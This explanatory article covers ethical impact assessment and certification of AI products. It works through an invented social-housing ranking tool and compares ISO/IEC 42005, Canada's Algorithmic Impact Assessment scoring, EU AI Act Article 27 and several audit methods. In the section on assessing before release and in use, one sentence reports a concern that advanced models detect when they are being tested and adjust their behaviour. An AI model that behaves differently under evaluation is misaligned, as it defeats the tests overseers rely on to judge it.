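# Ethical impact assessment and certification of AI products

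## What an ethical impact assessment is and what a certificate adds

An ethical impact assessment is a structured inquiry into the harms and benefits of an AI product for people, society and the environment. Assessors work out whom the product's outputs affect, how those people could benefit or be harmed, and what the maker or the buyer should change. The inquiry usually ends in a written report with a list of improvements, but it can also produce a grade or supply the evidence for a certificate. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024) gives the example of software that decides who gets a loan. An impact assessment of that software looks at whether, and how much, it affects the people who apply.

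Audit, certification, accreditation and labelling are related practices, and people often mix up their names. The practices differ in who does the checking and what is checked, which matters to anyone who has to rely on the result.

### Five terms, one product

The housing tool is an invented software product that ranks applications for social housing by urgency. It ranks 4,000 applications a year, 3,200 from people who speak the main language at home and 800 from people who do not. Caseworkers see the ranking when they make their decisions. Applicants never use the software, but it affects how urgent their cases look. They are therefore "affected people", a term that covers anyone affected by a product's outputs, whether or not they use it.

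The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025), defines impact assessment as a "formal, documented process" in which an organisation that develops, provides or uses AI considers how it affects individuals, groups and societies. The definition does not require anyone outside the organisation to take part, so a reader of the finished document may have to rely on the organisation's own account.

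An audit examines a product or organisation against stated expectations to hold someone to account. *AI auditing* (2024) adds that auditors must name a concrete target and work separately from the team that engineered it. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) counts internal audits as well as external ones, so auditors can come from the same company. Some products are hard to audit. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) uses "auditability" for the design features and working practices that make an audit possible. For example, if the housing tool kept no record of past rankings, nobody could check them later.

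In practice, assessments and audits overlap. Züger and colleagues call their method an audit, but it examines social, environmental and economic impacts much as an impact assessment does. One of the two goals of UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is to check AI systems against principles that UNESCO's member states have already adopted, as an audit would. The title is therefore a less reliable guide than who did the work and what expectations they applied.

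Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. By that definition a maker cannot certify itself, although some people use the word for self-assessment. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), researchers checked their own facial emotion recognition software against a published catalogue of criteria and acknowledge that an independent third party would have given additional validation.

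Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. The international definition in ANSI's *Difference Between Accreditation and Certification* adds "consistent operation". ISO points out that accreditation is not compulsory and that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. ISO does not certify anyone itself, so "ISO-certified" means that an outside body issued the certificate, and a buyer should ask which one.

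A label is a public mark that shows a result. The result may be a grade, so even a product with a poor grade can carry a label.

In the housing case, the five would look like this:

| Term | Who acts | What they do | What an outsider can then rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The housing office, with the maker's help | Ask whom the ranking could harm or help, and what to change | A documented inquiry, as honest as its authors |
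| Audit | A team that did not build the software | Check the ranking against a stated expectation, such as equal ranks for equal need | A conclusion for which someone has to answer |
| Certification | An outside certification body | Confirm in writing that the software meets a set of requirements | Those requirements, and nothing beyond them |
| Accreditation | A national accreditation body | Examine the certification body, never the software | The certifier's competence and impartiality |
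| Label | The body that runs the label scheme | Put the result on a public mark, say a C for privacy | A quick comparison with rival products |

A certificate adds a statement from someone other than the seller. It may add little knowledge about the product, since a thorough assessment can already have found everything the certifier confirms. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) explain the need for such a statement with the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons": buyers who cannot tell good products from bad ones discount every seller's claims, so a careful firm gains no advantage from its care. They consider publishing one's own test results a poor remedy, because a firm that documents its weaknesses gives plaintiffs and competitors material to use against it, while a rival that publishes nothing avoids this risk.

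They also cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample is small, and investors differ from public buyers such as housing offices, but a public buyer with no data scientists on staff probably also has trouble assessing the risks.

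### A certificate for the product or for its maker

Another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, concerns AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. A certificate against it covers the organisation. The Certification Working Group warns that people often mistake such certificates for product certificates, although certifiers issue the two under different rules. If the maker of the housing tool held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the housing office would know that the maker manages its AI work in an orderly way, but not whether the tool ranks the 800 applicants who speak another language at home as accurately as the other 3,200.

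Assessment methods differ in a similar way. Some set requirements for the system itself, others for how people design and introduce it. The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* describes advantages of both. System requirements are easy to verify, and assessors can use them to compare products. Process requirements work better where people disagree about what a value such as fairness entails. But on their own they invite what the group calls "fig leaf behaviour", especially from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments.

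Papakonstantinou and colleagues go further and want trust to rest on outcomes. They argue that we trust a car because of how it performs in tests and on the road, and that good manufacturing practice is not enough by itself. The comparison works less well for products built on generative AI, because no set of tests covers everything users might do. For those products, the Certification Working Group considers management and risk techniques critically important, and it proposes joint certificates that cover both the organisation and the specific product. The housing tool is an easier case because it does one thing, 4,000 times a year, and someone can compare its rankings with what caseworkers later found. A housing office therefore need not settle for evidence about process alone.

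Even a product certificate leaves out the setting in which the product is used. Papakonstantinou and colleagues object that most evaluation stops at the model and its outputs, while real effects depend on who uses the system, for what purpose and with what oversight. For example, two offices might buy the same tool for ranking housing applicants. In the first, caseworkers read every file and only glance at the ranking. In the second, they offer flats in ranked order until none are left. A family that the tool wrongly ranks low is more likely to miss out on a flat in the second office, even though the software is the same.

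### From environmental law to AI

Impact assessments were used in environmental law before they were applied to software. Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, federal agencies must state how a major planned action would affect the "quality of the human environment". Privacy and data protection law later adopted the same approach. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to assess high-risk uses of personal data in advance, and to consult the data protection authority if the risk stays high.

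In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. In early 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a short post urging the idea on a task force that the city was about to set up to examine its agencies' use of algorithms. In April Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) followed with a full proposal under the same main title. A public agency would assess its own systems for effects on fairness and justice, disclose systems before buying them, and invite public comment. Outside researchers would get access to review the systems over time, and affected people could challenge an inadequate assessment. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues noted that data protection assessments lacked most of this, since organisations did not share them with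 the public and no outside researchers reviewed them.

Reisman and colleagues wrote that environmental impact statements, the model for their proposal, had by no means solved environmental degradation, though observers credited them with making federal agencies more sensitive to environmental values and with informing the public. It is fair to expect similar results from impact assessments in general, which change what officials have to consider before they act but don't prevent them from acting badly.

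Governments and companies soon took an interest in ethical impact assessment. Canada began to require a checklist-style version from agencies that use algorithms, according to *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021). In 2020 the AI Ethics Impact Group proposed a label modelled on the energy-efficiency label, with a letter grade for each of six values, including privacy, justice and environmental sustainability. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, and in 2023 UNESCO published its assessment tool, mainly for officials who buy AI. In May 2025 ISO published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on impact assessment to organisations of any size or sector.

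As impact assessment spread to far more organisations, the role of affected people in it shrank. Under the 2018 proposal, the public had notice, a comment period and a route to challenge the agency. UNESCO encourages government bodies to publish completed assessments, and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 advises organisations to make their documentation available to interested parties "where appropriate".

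### Before release and in use

An environmental statement comes before a dam or motorway is built, which makes sense because the finished structure changes little. Software and its users change after release, so auditors distinguish work done before deployment (*ex ante*), during design and redeployment (*in media res*) and after deployment (*ex post*). The method of Züger and colleagues is *ex post*. Because of these changes, Reisman and colleagues wanted assessment both before deployment and at intervals during use, and UNESCO calls its tool a "living document".

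Assessing a product early leaves more options but provides less evidence. Before the housing office signs a contract, it can still demand changes or refuse the product, but its only evidence is old applications and the maker's tests. A year later it has 4,000 real rankings to examine, but it has also trained its staff and dropped its previous procedure, so giving up the product is much harder.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue for assessing AI products after release. Even a flawless test before release covers only one moment, they argue, because inputs later shift and users find purposes nobody planned for. They contrast AI with aviation and medicines, where regulators have long collected reports of accidents and side effects from actual use. They also worry that advanced models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. That concern matters a good deal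 for large general-purpose models but hardly applies to a program that sorts housing applications.

### Why many methods avoid a plain pass or fail

People who commission an assessment often want a yes-or-no answer on whether the product is ethical, but many methods don't give one. Züger and colleagues offer neither a label nor a compliance check. They hold that the public interest is not a status that an audit can verify, and they aim to give the public something to debate. The AI Ethics Impact Group grades products but leaves regulators and users to decide which grade is good enough.

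One reason is that values conflict. The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrates this with a lake. People who drink from it want little phosphate in the water, while those who fish in it want more, because it helps the fish. Both sides care about water quality, but no phosphate level is best for both. In AI, greater transparency can reduce privacy. A single verdict on a product with such a conflict depends on a decision about whose concern comes first, and readers of the verdict cannot see that decision.

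Fulfilment also comes in degrees. For example, the AI Ethics Impact Group lists four possible answers to the question of who can get information about a product's data and model: everyone, all people directly affected, only intermediaries (such as regulators, researchers and courts), or nobody. These answers are grades of openness, from full to none, and the grade a product needs depends on its use. Software that estimates whether a convicted person will reoffend would get the same grades in a parole hearing as in the planning of support after release, but the grades it ought to reach may differ between the two uses.

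A product's maker also learns little from a bare verdict. The emotion-recognition software in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* received a pass for reliability because its accuracy of 68.19% exceeded the 60% minimum, though it still gets nearly one face in three wrong. The researchers also count it as progress that the model's confidence in its predictions rose from 27% to 78.7%. Next to the accuracy figure, that looks more like overconfidence, which a "pass" doesn't reveal. A detailed finding, which gives a conclusion about one criterion and the evidence for it, is more useful to the people who have to improve the product. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which draws on experience with the same catalogue, notes that developers can turn such findings into concrete tasks.

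A pass-or-fail verdict is sometimes too coarse to report an assessment accurately. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses four ratings, the lowest of which means that the assessors did not get enough access to judge. A pass-or-fail scheme must either fail such a product, even though it may be good, or leave it out.

### The case for pass or fail

The US standards institute NIST faced this choice when it drew up criteria for security labels on internet-connected consumer devices. Its discussion draft, quoted in Alrich (2021), distinguishes between descriptive, graded and binary labels. Descriptive labels give facts without evaluating them. Binary labels, such as Energy Star and the US organic food seal, show only that a product has met a baseline. NIST (2021) proposed a binary label for the devices on the grounds that consumers "generally do not have the expertise" to tell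 different technical requirements apart (quoted in The Cyber Post).

NIST's final recommendation kept the single mark and added a second layer of detail for those who want it, according to Mondaq's *NIST Publishes Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things*. NIST conceded that some of the information it wanted to convey would not fit on a binary label, so the label can only point buyers to that information.

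In the housing case, clarity for shoppers is perhaps a weaker argument for a certificate than enforcement, because the buyer is an institution that can read a report. A housing office can write "must hold certificate X" into a tender, and a court can establish whether the supplier holds it. A court would find "should perform well on fairness" much harder to enforce. A single verdict is also harder to present selectively than a set of grades, since a maker with five good grades and one very bad one will advertise the five. A verdict also fits the office's decision, which is whether to use the tool.

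However, someone with the authority to do so must set the pass mark. The Certification Working Group points to a catalogue of more than 170 frameworks for ethical AI, which overlap in part but differ in many ways, and argues that only governments have the democratic backing to decide what certificates should aim for. Papakonstantinou and colleagues also fear that firms will do no more than minimum standards require, because they gain nothing by exceeding them.

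The two approaches combine fairly well. The AI Ethics Impact Group suggests that regulators demand minimum grades for risky uses, which puts a pass mark on a graded scale. UNESCO's tool consists mostly of open questions, but it starts with a screen that works like a verdict, since a system for social scoring or mass surveillance should go no further. For the housing tool, the office could enforce a few hard minimums, and the maker could use graded findings above them to decide what to fix.

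### The steps of an assessment

Grades and verdicts come late in the work. For the housing tool, as for most products, the order is roughly this:

1. Decide what to assess, how deeply, and who does it.
2. Identify the affected people and weigh the harms and benefits.
3. Choose criteria and make them checkable.
4. Gather evidence and record a finding on each criterion.
5. Turn the findings into a graded result, if the method has one.
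6. Grant, limit or refuse a certificate, if the maker has applied for one.
7. Recommend changes, check that the maker carries them out, and reassess when the product or its use changes.

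## Deciding what to assess, how deeply and who does it

Assessors of the housing tool first have to decide on the system boundary, the line around what they will examine. They could examine only the model, the trained program that turns the facts in an application into an urgency score. They could examine the whole product, which also includes the application form, the screen where caseworkers see the ranking, and the maker's instructions. Or they could examine the product as this office uses it, which adds the caseworkers, their workload and the way they hand out flats.

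The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 lets the organisation decide what an assessment covers. The organisation can assess a whole system or a single component that users work with directly, and it decides whether one assessment should cover several connected AI systems. A note in the draft adds that a change to one component can alter the effects of the whole system.

### How a narrow boundary hides harm

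Suppose the model gives two applications the same score whenever their forms contain the same facts. Assessors who test only the model will find nothing wrong, even though applicants who fill in the form in a second language may leave out facts that could affect their score, such as a damp bedroom or a landlord's notice to quit. Assessors can find this problem if they also examine the form, and translating a form is cheap. If they examine how caseworkers use the scores too, they can find out how much harm the problem does. Where caseworkers have time to read only the top 1,000 files, a family ranked 1,100th has lost its best chance of someone noticing what the form left out.

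Fairness research has run into the same difficulty. Black and colleagues (2023) report that attempts to make models fairer often have little practical effect and can worsen the disparities they are meant to reduce. They write that earlier scholars blamed this on a failure to look at the whole system, because developers correct for bias at only a few points when making a model.

An assessment that covers only a tool's output can miss how that output affects people. *When is a decision automated* describes a "visa streaming" tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020. The tool put applicants into three risk levels, partly based on nationality, and officers scrutinised those at higher levels more closely. An assessment of the output alone would have found a program that sorted applications and refused nobody. But the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the law firm Foxglove,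 which challenged the tool in 2020, objected that people of suspect nationalities got higher risk scores and therefore closer scrutiny. The public had not known about the practice until that challenge.

A government can rule out the narrow boundary in advance. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds about 97 federal institutions, covers systems that only assist an official. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is covered if it produces a score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees before deciding. The guide gives triage of applications by machine-defined criteria as an example, so a federal version of the housing tool would be covered even though caseworkers make the decisions.

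Another reason to include caseworkers within the boundary is that makers often offer human review as the main safeguard. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, points out in a checklist that the effectiveness of human oversight depends heavily on how an organisation designs and carries it out.

An assessment with a wide boundary takes longer, and the maker of the housing tool can't know how every customer will use it. It makes sense for the maker to assess the product for its intended uses and for each housing office to assess its own use. The boundary should probably include everyone who acts on the output, but nothing further. The shortage of flats harms applicants far more than any ranking does, but assessing software can't fix it. Assessors should also write down what they left out, or readers may assume that they checked the caseworkers and found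 no problems.

### Matching the effort to the stakes

Screening is a short check used to decide how much assessment a product needs. A housing office that uses dozens of programs, for example, would waste money on a full assessment of its spam filter. ISO's draft suggests that an organisation can screen a system with a brief version of the impact assessment, then do the full one if the system turns out to be high-risk. An organisation that assesses only high-risk systems should record what it means by "high-risk" and what triggers an assessment.

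Some rules screen by the type of task. The Canadian scope guide leaves out spam filters, checks that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, and sorting by criteria that are set in legislation and need no judgement, such as age or province of residence. It also leaves out tests on sample data, but it includes pilots as soon as their outputs contribute to decisions about real people. Without that rule, the housing office might run a trial on real applicants for a year and assess the tool afterwards.

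Other methods screen by points or by topic. IEEE's certification programme assigns products to impact levels, and the German MISSION KI standard determines the need for protection separately for each value. Canada's points system is worth examining in detail because the government publishes the rules and many of the results.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), for every system under the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version, which has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, meaning the measures that a department takes against the risks. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

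| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The questions about data can therefore add slightly more points than the questions about what the decision does to people's rights, health and income.

Mitigation answers earn separate points. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points deducts 15% from its raw score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels applies, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact".

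The level in turn determines what the department has to do. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision of the directive, contains these requirements among others:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Review by outside experts | None | At least one | At least one | At least two |
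| Explanation | General, published | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Analysis of effects on different population groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Human role | System may decide without direct human involvement | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

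The rule that a human makes the final decision at Levels III and IV predates the draft and appears in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

A few sample answers for the housing tool show how points accumulate. The point values come from a Canadian department's published assessment, which used an older version of the questionnaire, so they illustrate the method but are not the current values. The tool supports an official's decision without replacing it (2 points). It uses personal information (4), and uses it in decisions about the same people (2). It draws on several data sources (4) and exchanges data with other IT systems (4). These five answers already total 16 points, and none of them concerns harm to an applicant.

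Suppose that all 65 answers in the current version add up to 92 points. That is 54% of 169, so the tool is at Level III and a caseworker must make the final decision. If the office also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, its score falls by 15% to 78.2, or 46%, which is Level II. The office could then allocate flats using the ranking alone, without a caseworker's decision. It can earn most of the mitigation points with audit trails, data-quality procedures, privacy measures and ways to appeal. Those are useful, but it seems odd that good records should remove the need for a human decision. The deduction is also all or nothing, so an office with 79% of the mitigation points gets none.

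A more serious weakness is the instruction to choose the lowest-scoring option when a department doesn't know the answer to a question. The impact section covers, among other topics, how well the system performs for people with different personal characteristics. An office that has never checked how the tool ranks the 800 applicants who speak another language at home would get a lower risk score than an office that checked and found a problem. Counting an unknown as high risk until someone has evidence would give offices a reason to check.

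#### A published result

The sample values come from Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which covers a tool similar to the housing one. Officers recalculate an unemployment benefit when new information about the claim arrives, which happens about 300,000 times a year. A model predicts whether each recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department closes those with no predicted change and gives priority to the rest. It reports that the model identifies unchanged claims correctly 90% of the time, and that the worst case is when the model marks a claim as unchanged but the person deserves a higher benefit. Officers check a random sample of the claims marked as unchanged and recalculate if a claimant asks.

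The tool scored 30 points, 18 of them from questions about data, which put it at Level I. The department rated the effect on claimants' rights, equality, health and income as "little to no impact" throughout. It justified several of these ratings with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, which has no bearing on claimants' rights. It also stated in one place that the system connects to other IT systems and in another that it works in a closed system with no such connections. An outside reviewer would probably have queried both points, but Level I requires no outside review, and a department's own answers determine the level.

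Levels from different years are also hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for what appears to be a similar benefits tool show a lower raw score (27) but a higher level (II). A likely reason is that the questionnaire changed, since the Secretariat has revised it several times.

### Timing, thresholds and roles under ISO/IEC 42005

Canada's government sets the thresholds for its departments, whereas an organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42005 sets its own. Under the standard's final draft, the organisation defines thresholds for "sensitive uses", which can significantly harm people or society, and for "restricted uses", which laws, contracts or its own policies limit. It also defines its own scale of impacts. This flexibility makes sense for a standard that has to suit both hospitals and games studios. But a company can set a threshold so that its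 own products fall just below it, so a customer who is told that a product "did not require a full assessment" should ask to see how the company defined the threshold.

ISO's draft lists tasks that somebody in the organisation should be responsible for. These are setting the scope, securing resources, making documents available and consulting those who can contribute, including developers, lawyers and labour representatives. Somebody also has to report the results and decide who approves them and where to refer disagreements. The organisation should choose the people responsible for their competence and give them access to the information they need. In the housing office, a data protection officer might be a natural choice, but would need a senior caseworker to explain what happens to a file after the ranking.

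Under the draft, an organisation should consider a new assessment when something changes, such as the system's use, users, data or performance, the law, or the region where it operates, and should finish any reassessment before the change takes effect. The draft sets no fixed interval. Canada's rules are stricter on timing. Departments complete the AIA when design begins and again before launch, then review it on a schedule, perhaps more often for Levels III and IV or for systems that affect many people.

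ISO's draft and the Canadian scope guide treat retraining differently. Suppose the maker of the housing tool retrains its model every year on new applications. Under ISO's draft, a change in the data is a reason to consider reassessment. The Canadian guide exempts retraining that doesn't significantly affect a system's analytical capabilities or functioning. A retrained model could keep the same capabilities and still rank some groups of applicants lower than before, so the office should compare the old and new rankings each year before it relies on the exemption.

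### The fundamental rights impact assessment in EU law

ISO's guidance is voluntary, but Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires certain "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, to carry out one kind of impact assessment for high-risk AI. This is separate from the conformity assessment that the Act requires of makers. As adopted in 2024, Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. It also applies to any company that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

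Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, and the Act's preamble counts housing assistance among these. The housing tool ranks people by urgency and does not test eligibility, so its maker might argue that Annex III does not cover it. That argument would be risky because the ranking can decide who goes without a flat.

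Before first use, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which kinds of people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if harm occurs, including its internal governance and its complaints procedure.

The list extends the assessment beyond the software. To complete the first item, for example, a housing office must describe its own process. Deployers must also notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment guide* notes that they can combine the document with a data protection impact assessment if it contains everything that both laws require.

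The duty does not apply yet. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments are in force and that the obligations for high-risk systems under Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers access to essential services. Public authorities may have longer for systems they already use. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, written before the proposal was adopted, puts their deadline at 2 August 2030. An office that plans to buy the tool in 2028 should therefore plan for the assessment now, while one that already has it might have almost four more years.

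Lawmakers kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026). EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, worries that deployers might cover only risks to data, because a provision lets them refer to their data protection assessment. An assessment of the housing tool could then miss a serious harm, since an office can store every application securely, delete it on time and still leave the wrong family waiting. Much may depend on the template for these assessments, which the European Commission listed among the guidance it was preparing when it proposed the Omnibus.

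### Choosing the assessor

Article 27 gives the job to the user of the system, and Canada's AIA does the same. For the housing tool, the maker or an outside team could also do the work:

| | The maker | The housing office | An outside assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Staff time, once for all customers | Staff time, again at every office | Fees, and often months of waiting |
| Access | Full access to model and data, little knowledge of daily use | Full view of daily use, access to the model only if the contract grants it | Whatever the maker and the office hand over |
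| Independence | Weak, because it wants to sell the tool | Independent of the maker, but inclined to defend its own purchase | Strongest, if it has no other ties to them |

Assessments vary widely in the time and expertise they require. An older version of the Canadian questionnaire took "at least 35 minutes", according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* web page, though collecting the information beforehand surely takes longer. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests allowing one to three months for an outside review. It calls for reviewers with about five years of relevant experience and recommends using several, since few people can judge both the statistics and the ethics.

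Assessors' access to a system depends mostly on the contract. The Canadian directive requires departments that license proprietary software to keep the right to test it and to let outside parties audit it when an investigation or court case requires it. A housing office should negotiate the same right before it signs, because afterwards the maker has little reason to agree. The peer review guide likewise recommends that reviewers see the model where possible. Reviewers first check the department's AIA answers. If they find discrepancies, they stop the review until the department has dealt with them, because a wrong answer could put the system at the wrong impact level.

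An outside reviewer is not necessarily independent. The guide lists earlier work on the system, personal or institutional ties and payment for the review as possible conflicts of interest. It also advises against two departments reviewing each other's systems. It allows payment (a ban would leave few reviewers) but recommends that the amount be fair and documented and, where possible, paid to the reviewer's institution. This caution is reasonable, since experiments in other fields have found that how auditors are paid affects what they report.

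For a tool with stakes like the housing tool's, a mixed arrangement is probably best. The maker supplies test results and access, the office leads the assessment because it knows the use, and at least one outside expert checks the answers. If several offices use the same tool, they could share the cost of examining the model and each assess only their own procedures.

### Bringing in affected people

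None of these assessors is affected by the ranking. *Assembling Accountability* (2023) asks whom an algorithmic impact assessment empowers and how it can include different kinds of expertise. It argues that answering these questions requires changes in who holds power and resources when organisations develop, buy and run these systems. In the housing case, an applicant who filled in the form in a second language knows something that a data scientist does not, but can take part in the assessment only if the office includes them.

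Existing rules encourage such involvement more than they require it. The Canadian peer review guide recommends including people from affected groups "where possible", and the preamble to the EU AI Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of those groups. In the AIA, consultation earns at most 10 mitigation points. The department with the benefits tool consulted its own data, policy, legal, communications and privacy staff but nobody outside the federal government, and it still met the requirements for its level.

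The earlier a consultation takes place, the more it can change. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), by the research institute Data & Society and the GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US governments, is for officials who want community input before they adopt a system. Staff identify the groups the system would affect and plan how to reach them, so that staff can find false assumptions in the design before launch. The housing office would therefore talk to applicants before writing the tender. Applicants could then still argue against buying a ranking tool at all, or ask for a form in their own language, which the office could make a condition of the contract.

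Between the contract and the launch, applicants and tenants' groups can influence mainly what the housing office controls, such as how many files caseworkers read in full and how the office explains a refusal. After launch, they can only complain or appeal. This may correct a single decision, but it affects the design only if someone collects the complaints and appeals and looks for a pattern. Publication often comes too late to help. Canadian departments publish the final AIA after the second round, shortly before launch, when they have already built or bought the system. If the housing office published its first draft with the tender, applicants and tenants' groups could comment while the specification could still be changed.

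## Identifying and weighing harms and benefits

Once the assessors of the housing tool know what they are examining, they have to find out how the tool affects people and how much each effect matters. Some harms are easy to predict, such as an urgent case ending up far down the list. Assessors discover others only by asking people who have seen the product in use or who live with the results. Their findings therefore depend heavily on their method, because assessors using different methods ask different people different questions.

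### UNESCO: questions under each principle

UNESCO's tool begins with scoping questions, in which officials describe and justify the system. They have to say whether they considered doing the job without an algorithm and, if so, why they prefer AI. The housing office, for example, might compare its AI system with a points table that a caseworker can fill in by hand. Officials also have to say whether they considered simpler kinds of AI. They then list the groups the system is most likely to affect, and consider who needs it most and who has the least power to influence it. In the housing case, a family in a damp flat might fit both descriptions.

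The rest of the tool has seven chapters on principles, from safety and security to awareness and literacy. In each chapter, officials answer questions about safeguards and then fill in one table of positive impacts and one of negative impacts. In the fairness chapter, for example, they report whether anyone has tested the algorithm with different groups and whether its accuracy differed between them. To answer honestly, the office must either find out how the algorithm treats the 800 applicants who speak another language at home or admit that nobody has checked.

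In the table of negative impacts, officials also record which extreme cases would justify stopping the system at once and which would call for an investigation and redress. Settling this before launch is sensible because the office can still easily give up the tool.

Sorting effects by principle can split a single harm across several chapters of an assessment. Suppose an applicant misunderstands the form, the tool underrates the case, and the office's letter explains nothing. The family experiences this as one misfortune, but officials would record it in separate chapters on fairness, human oversight and transparency. UNESCO acknowledges that an impact often involves several principles and encourages teams to keep this in mind. It also asks officials to consult affected people in proportion to the project's scale and likely impact, which gives a busy office some room to do very little consultation.

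### Z-Inspection: scenarios and conflicts between values

Z-Inspection is a voluntary assessment process that relies on discussion among experts. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) recounts that it started when computer scientists tried to apply the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines to a real system. They could judge the system's technical properties but not field-specific questions or every ethical question, so they brought in other experts. Z-Inspection's developers have since used it on four healthcare systems and one that monitors heather fields from satellite images.

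In the set-up phase, the team checks for conflicts of interest, agrees on the boundary of the assessment and recruits its members. Vetter and colleagues found that a team of 10 to 20 people works best, including specialists in the field, engineers, lawyers, ethicists and users.

In the assessment phase, the organisation that owns the system presents it in a series of workshops. The team then writes "socio-technical scenarios", which describe who will use the product, in what setting, and what they expect from it. Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tend to control how the system's use is described, so they ask owners for precise claims with evidence. Working groups of people with similar backgrounds then write separate reports on the problems they see.

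A catalogue of common tensions, such as accuracy against fairness or efficiency against safety, helps members without training in ethics to explain why a technical problem matters. The whole team decides what kind of conflict each tension is:

- In a true dilemma, the two values really do exclude each other, and the owner should say openly which one it has put first.
- In a dilemma in practice, the conflict comes from present limits, such as too little data, and more work could ease it.
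- In a false dilemma, an option exists that satisfies both values.

Members also match each problem to the seven requirements in the EU guidelines, which include transparency and human oversight. In the final phase the team makes recommendations to the owner.

For the housing tool, a scenario could follow a caseworker who has 60 new files on a Monday and time to read 20. This would reveal issues that a description of the software would not. An engineer would learn that a small ranking error near 20th place matters more than a large one near the bottom, and a lawyer might ask whether a family in 45th place has received any decision at all.

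The discussion also preserves disagreements, which a questionnaire with one box per answer tends to hide. When a team assessed a tool to help dermatologists judge skin lesions, two well-founded expert opinions conflicted, and debating them openly led the developers to refine the tool's main goal.

The process takes a lot of people's time. In one assessment, more than 40 experts listed over 50 problems in the terms of their different fields, and the team resorted to language software to find the duplicates. The experts are unpaid volunteers, and in past cases they could not review code or try to break into a system. Vetter and colleagues list representatives of affected populations among the roles a team should fill, but their example team of 15 has none. In the housing case, such a team would include no applicants, because the system's users are caseworkers.

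### Impact-AI: interviews and a five-colour rating

The Impact-AI method comes from Züger and colleagues, who designed it mainly for projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. Outside auditors study a system that is already in use. They read public and internal documents, talk to independent experts in the field and adapt their questions to the project. Then they hold at least four interviews, which together cover 68 topics and 218 questions:

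| Interview | Whom auditors ask | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Project governance | Organisational lead | Goals, results so far, reasons for using AI, who decides |
| Project sustainability | Organisational lead | Accessibility, participation, possible harms, working conditions, funding |
| System facts | Technical lead | Model, data, performance |
| System sustainability | Technical lead | Discrimination, privacy, security, energy, materials, reuse |

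The auditors code the transcripts and documents against 32 criteria in six clusters: governance, transparency and participation, facts about the model and data, and social, environmental and economic sustainability. They rate the results on a five-colour scale from green (good) to red (bad).

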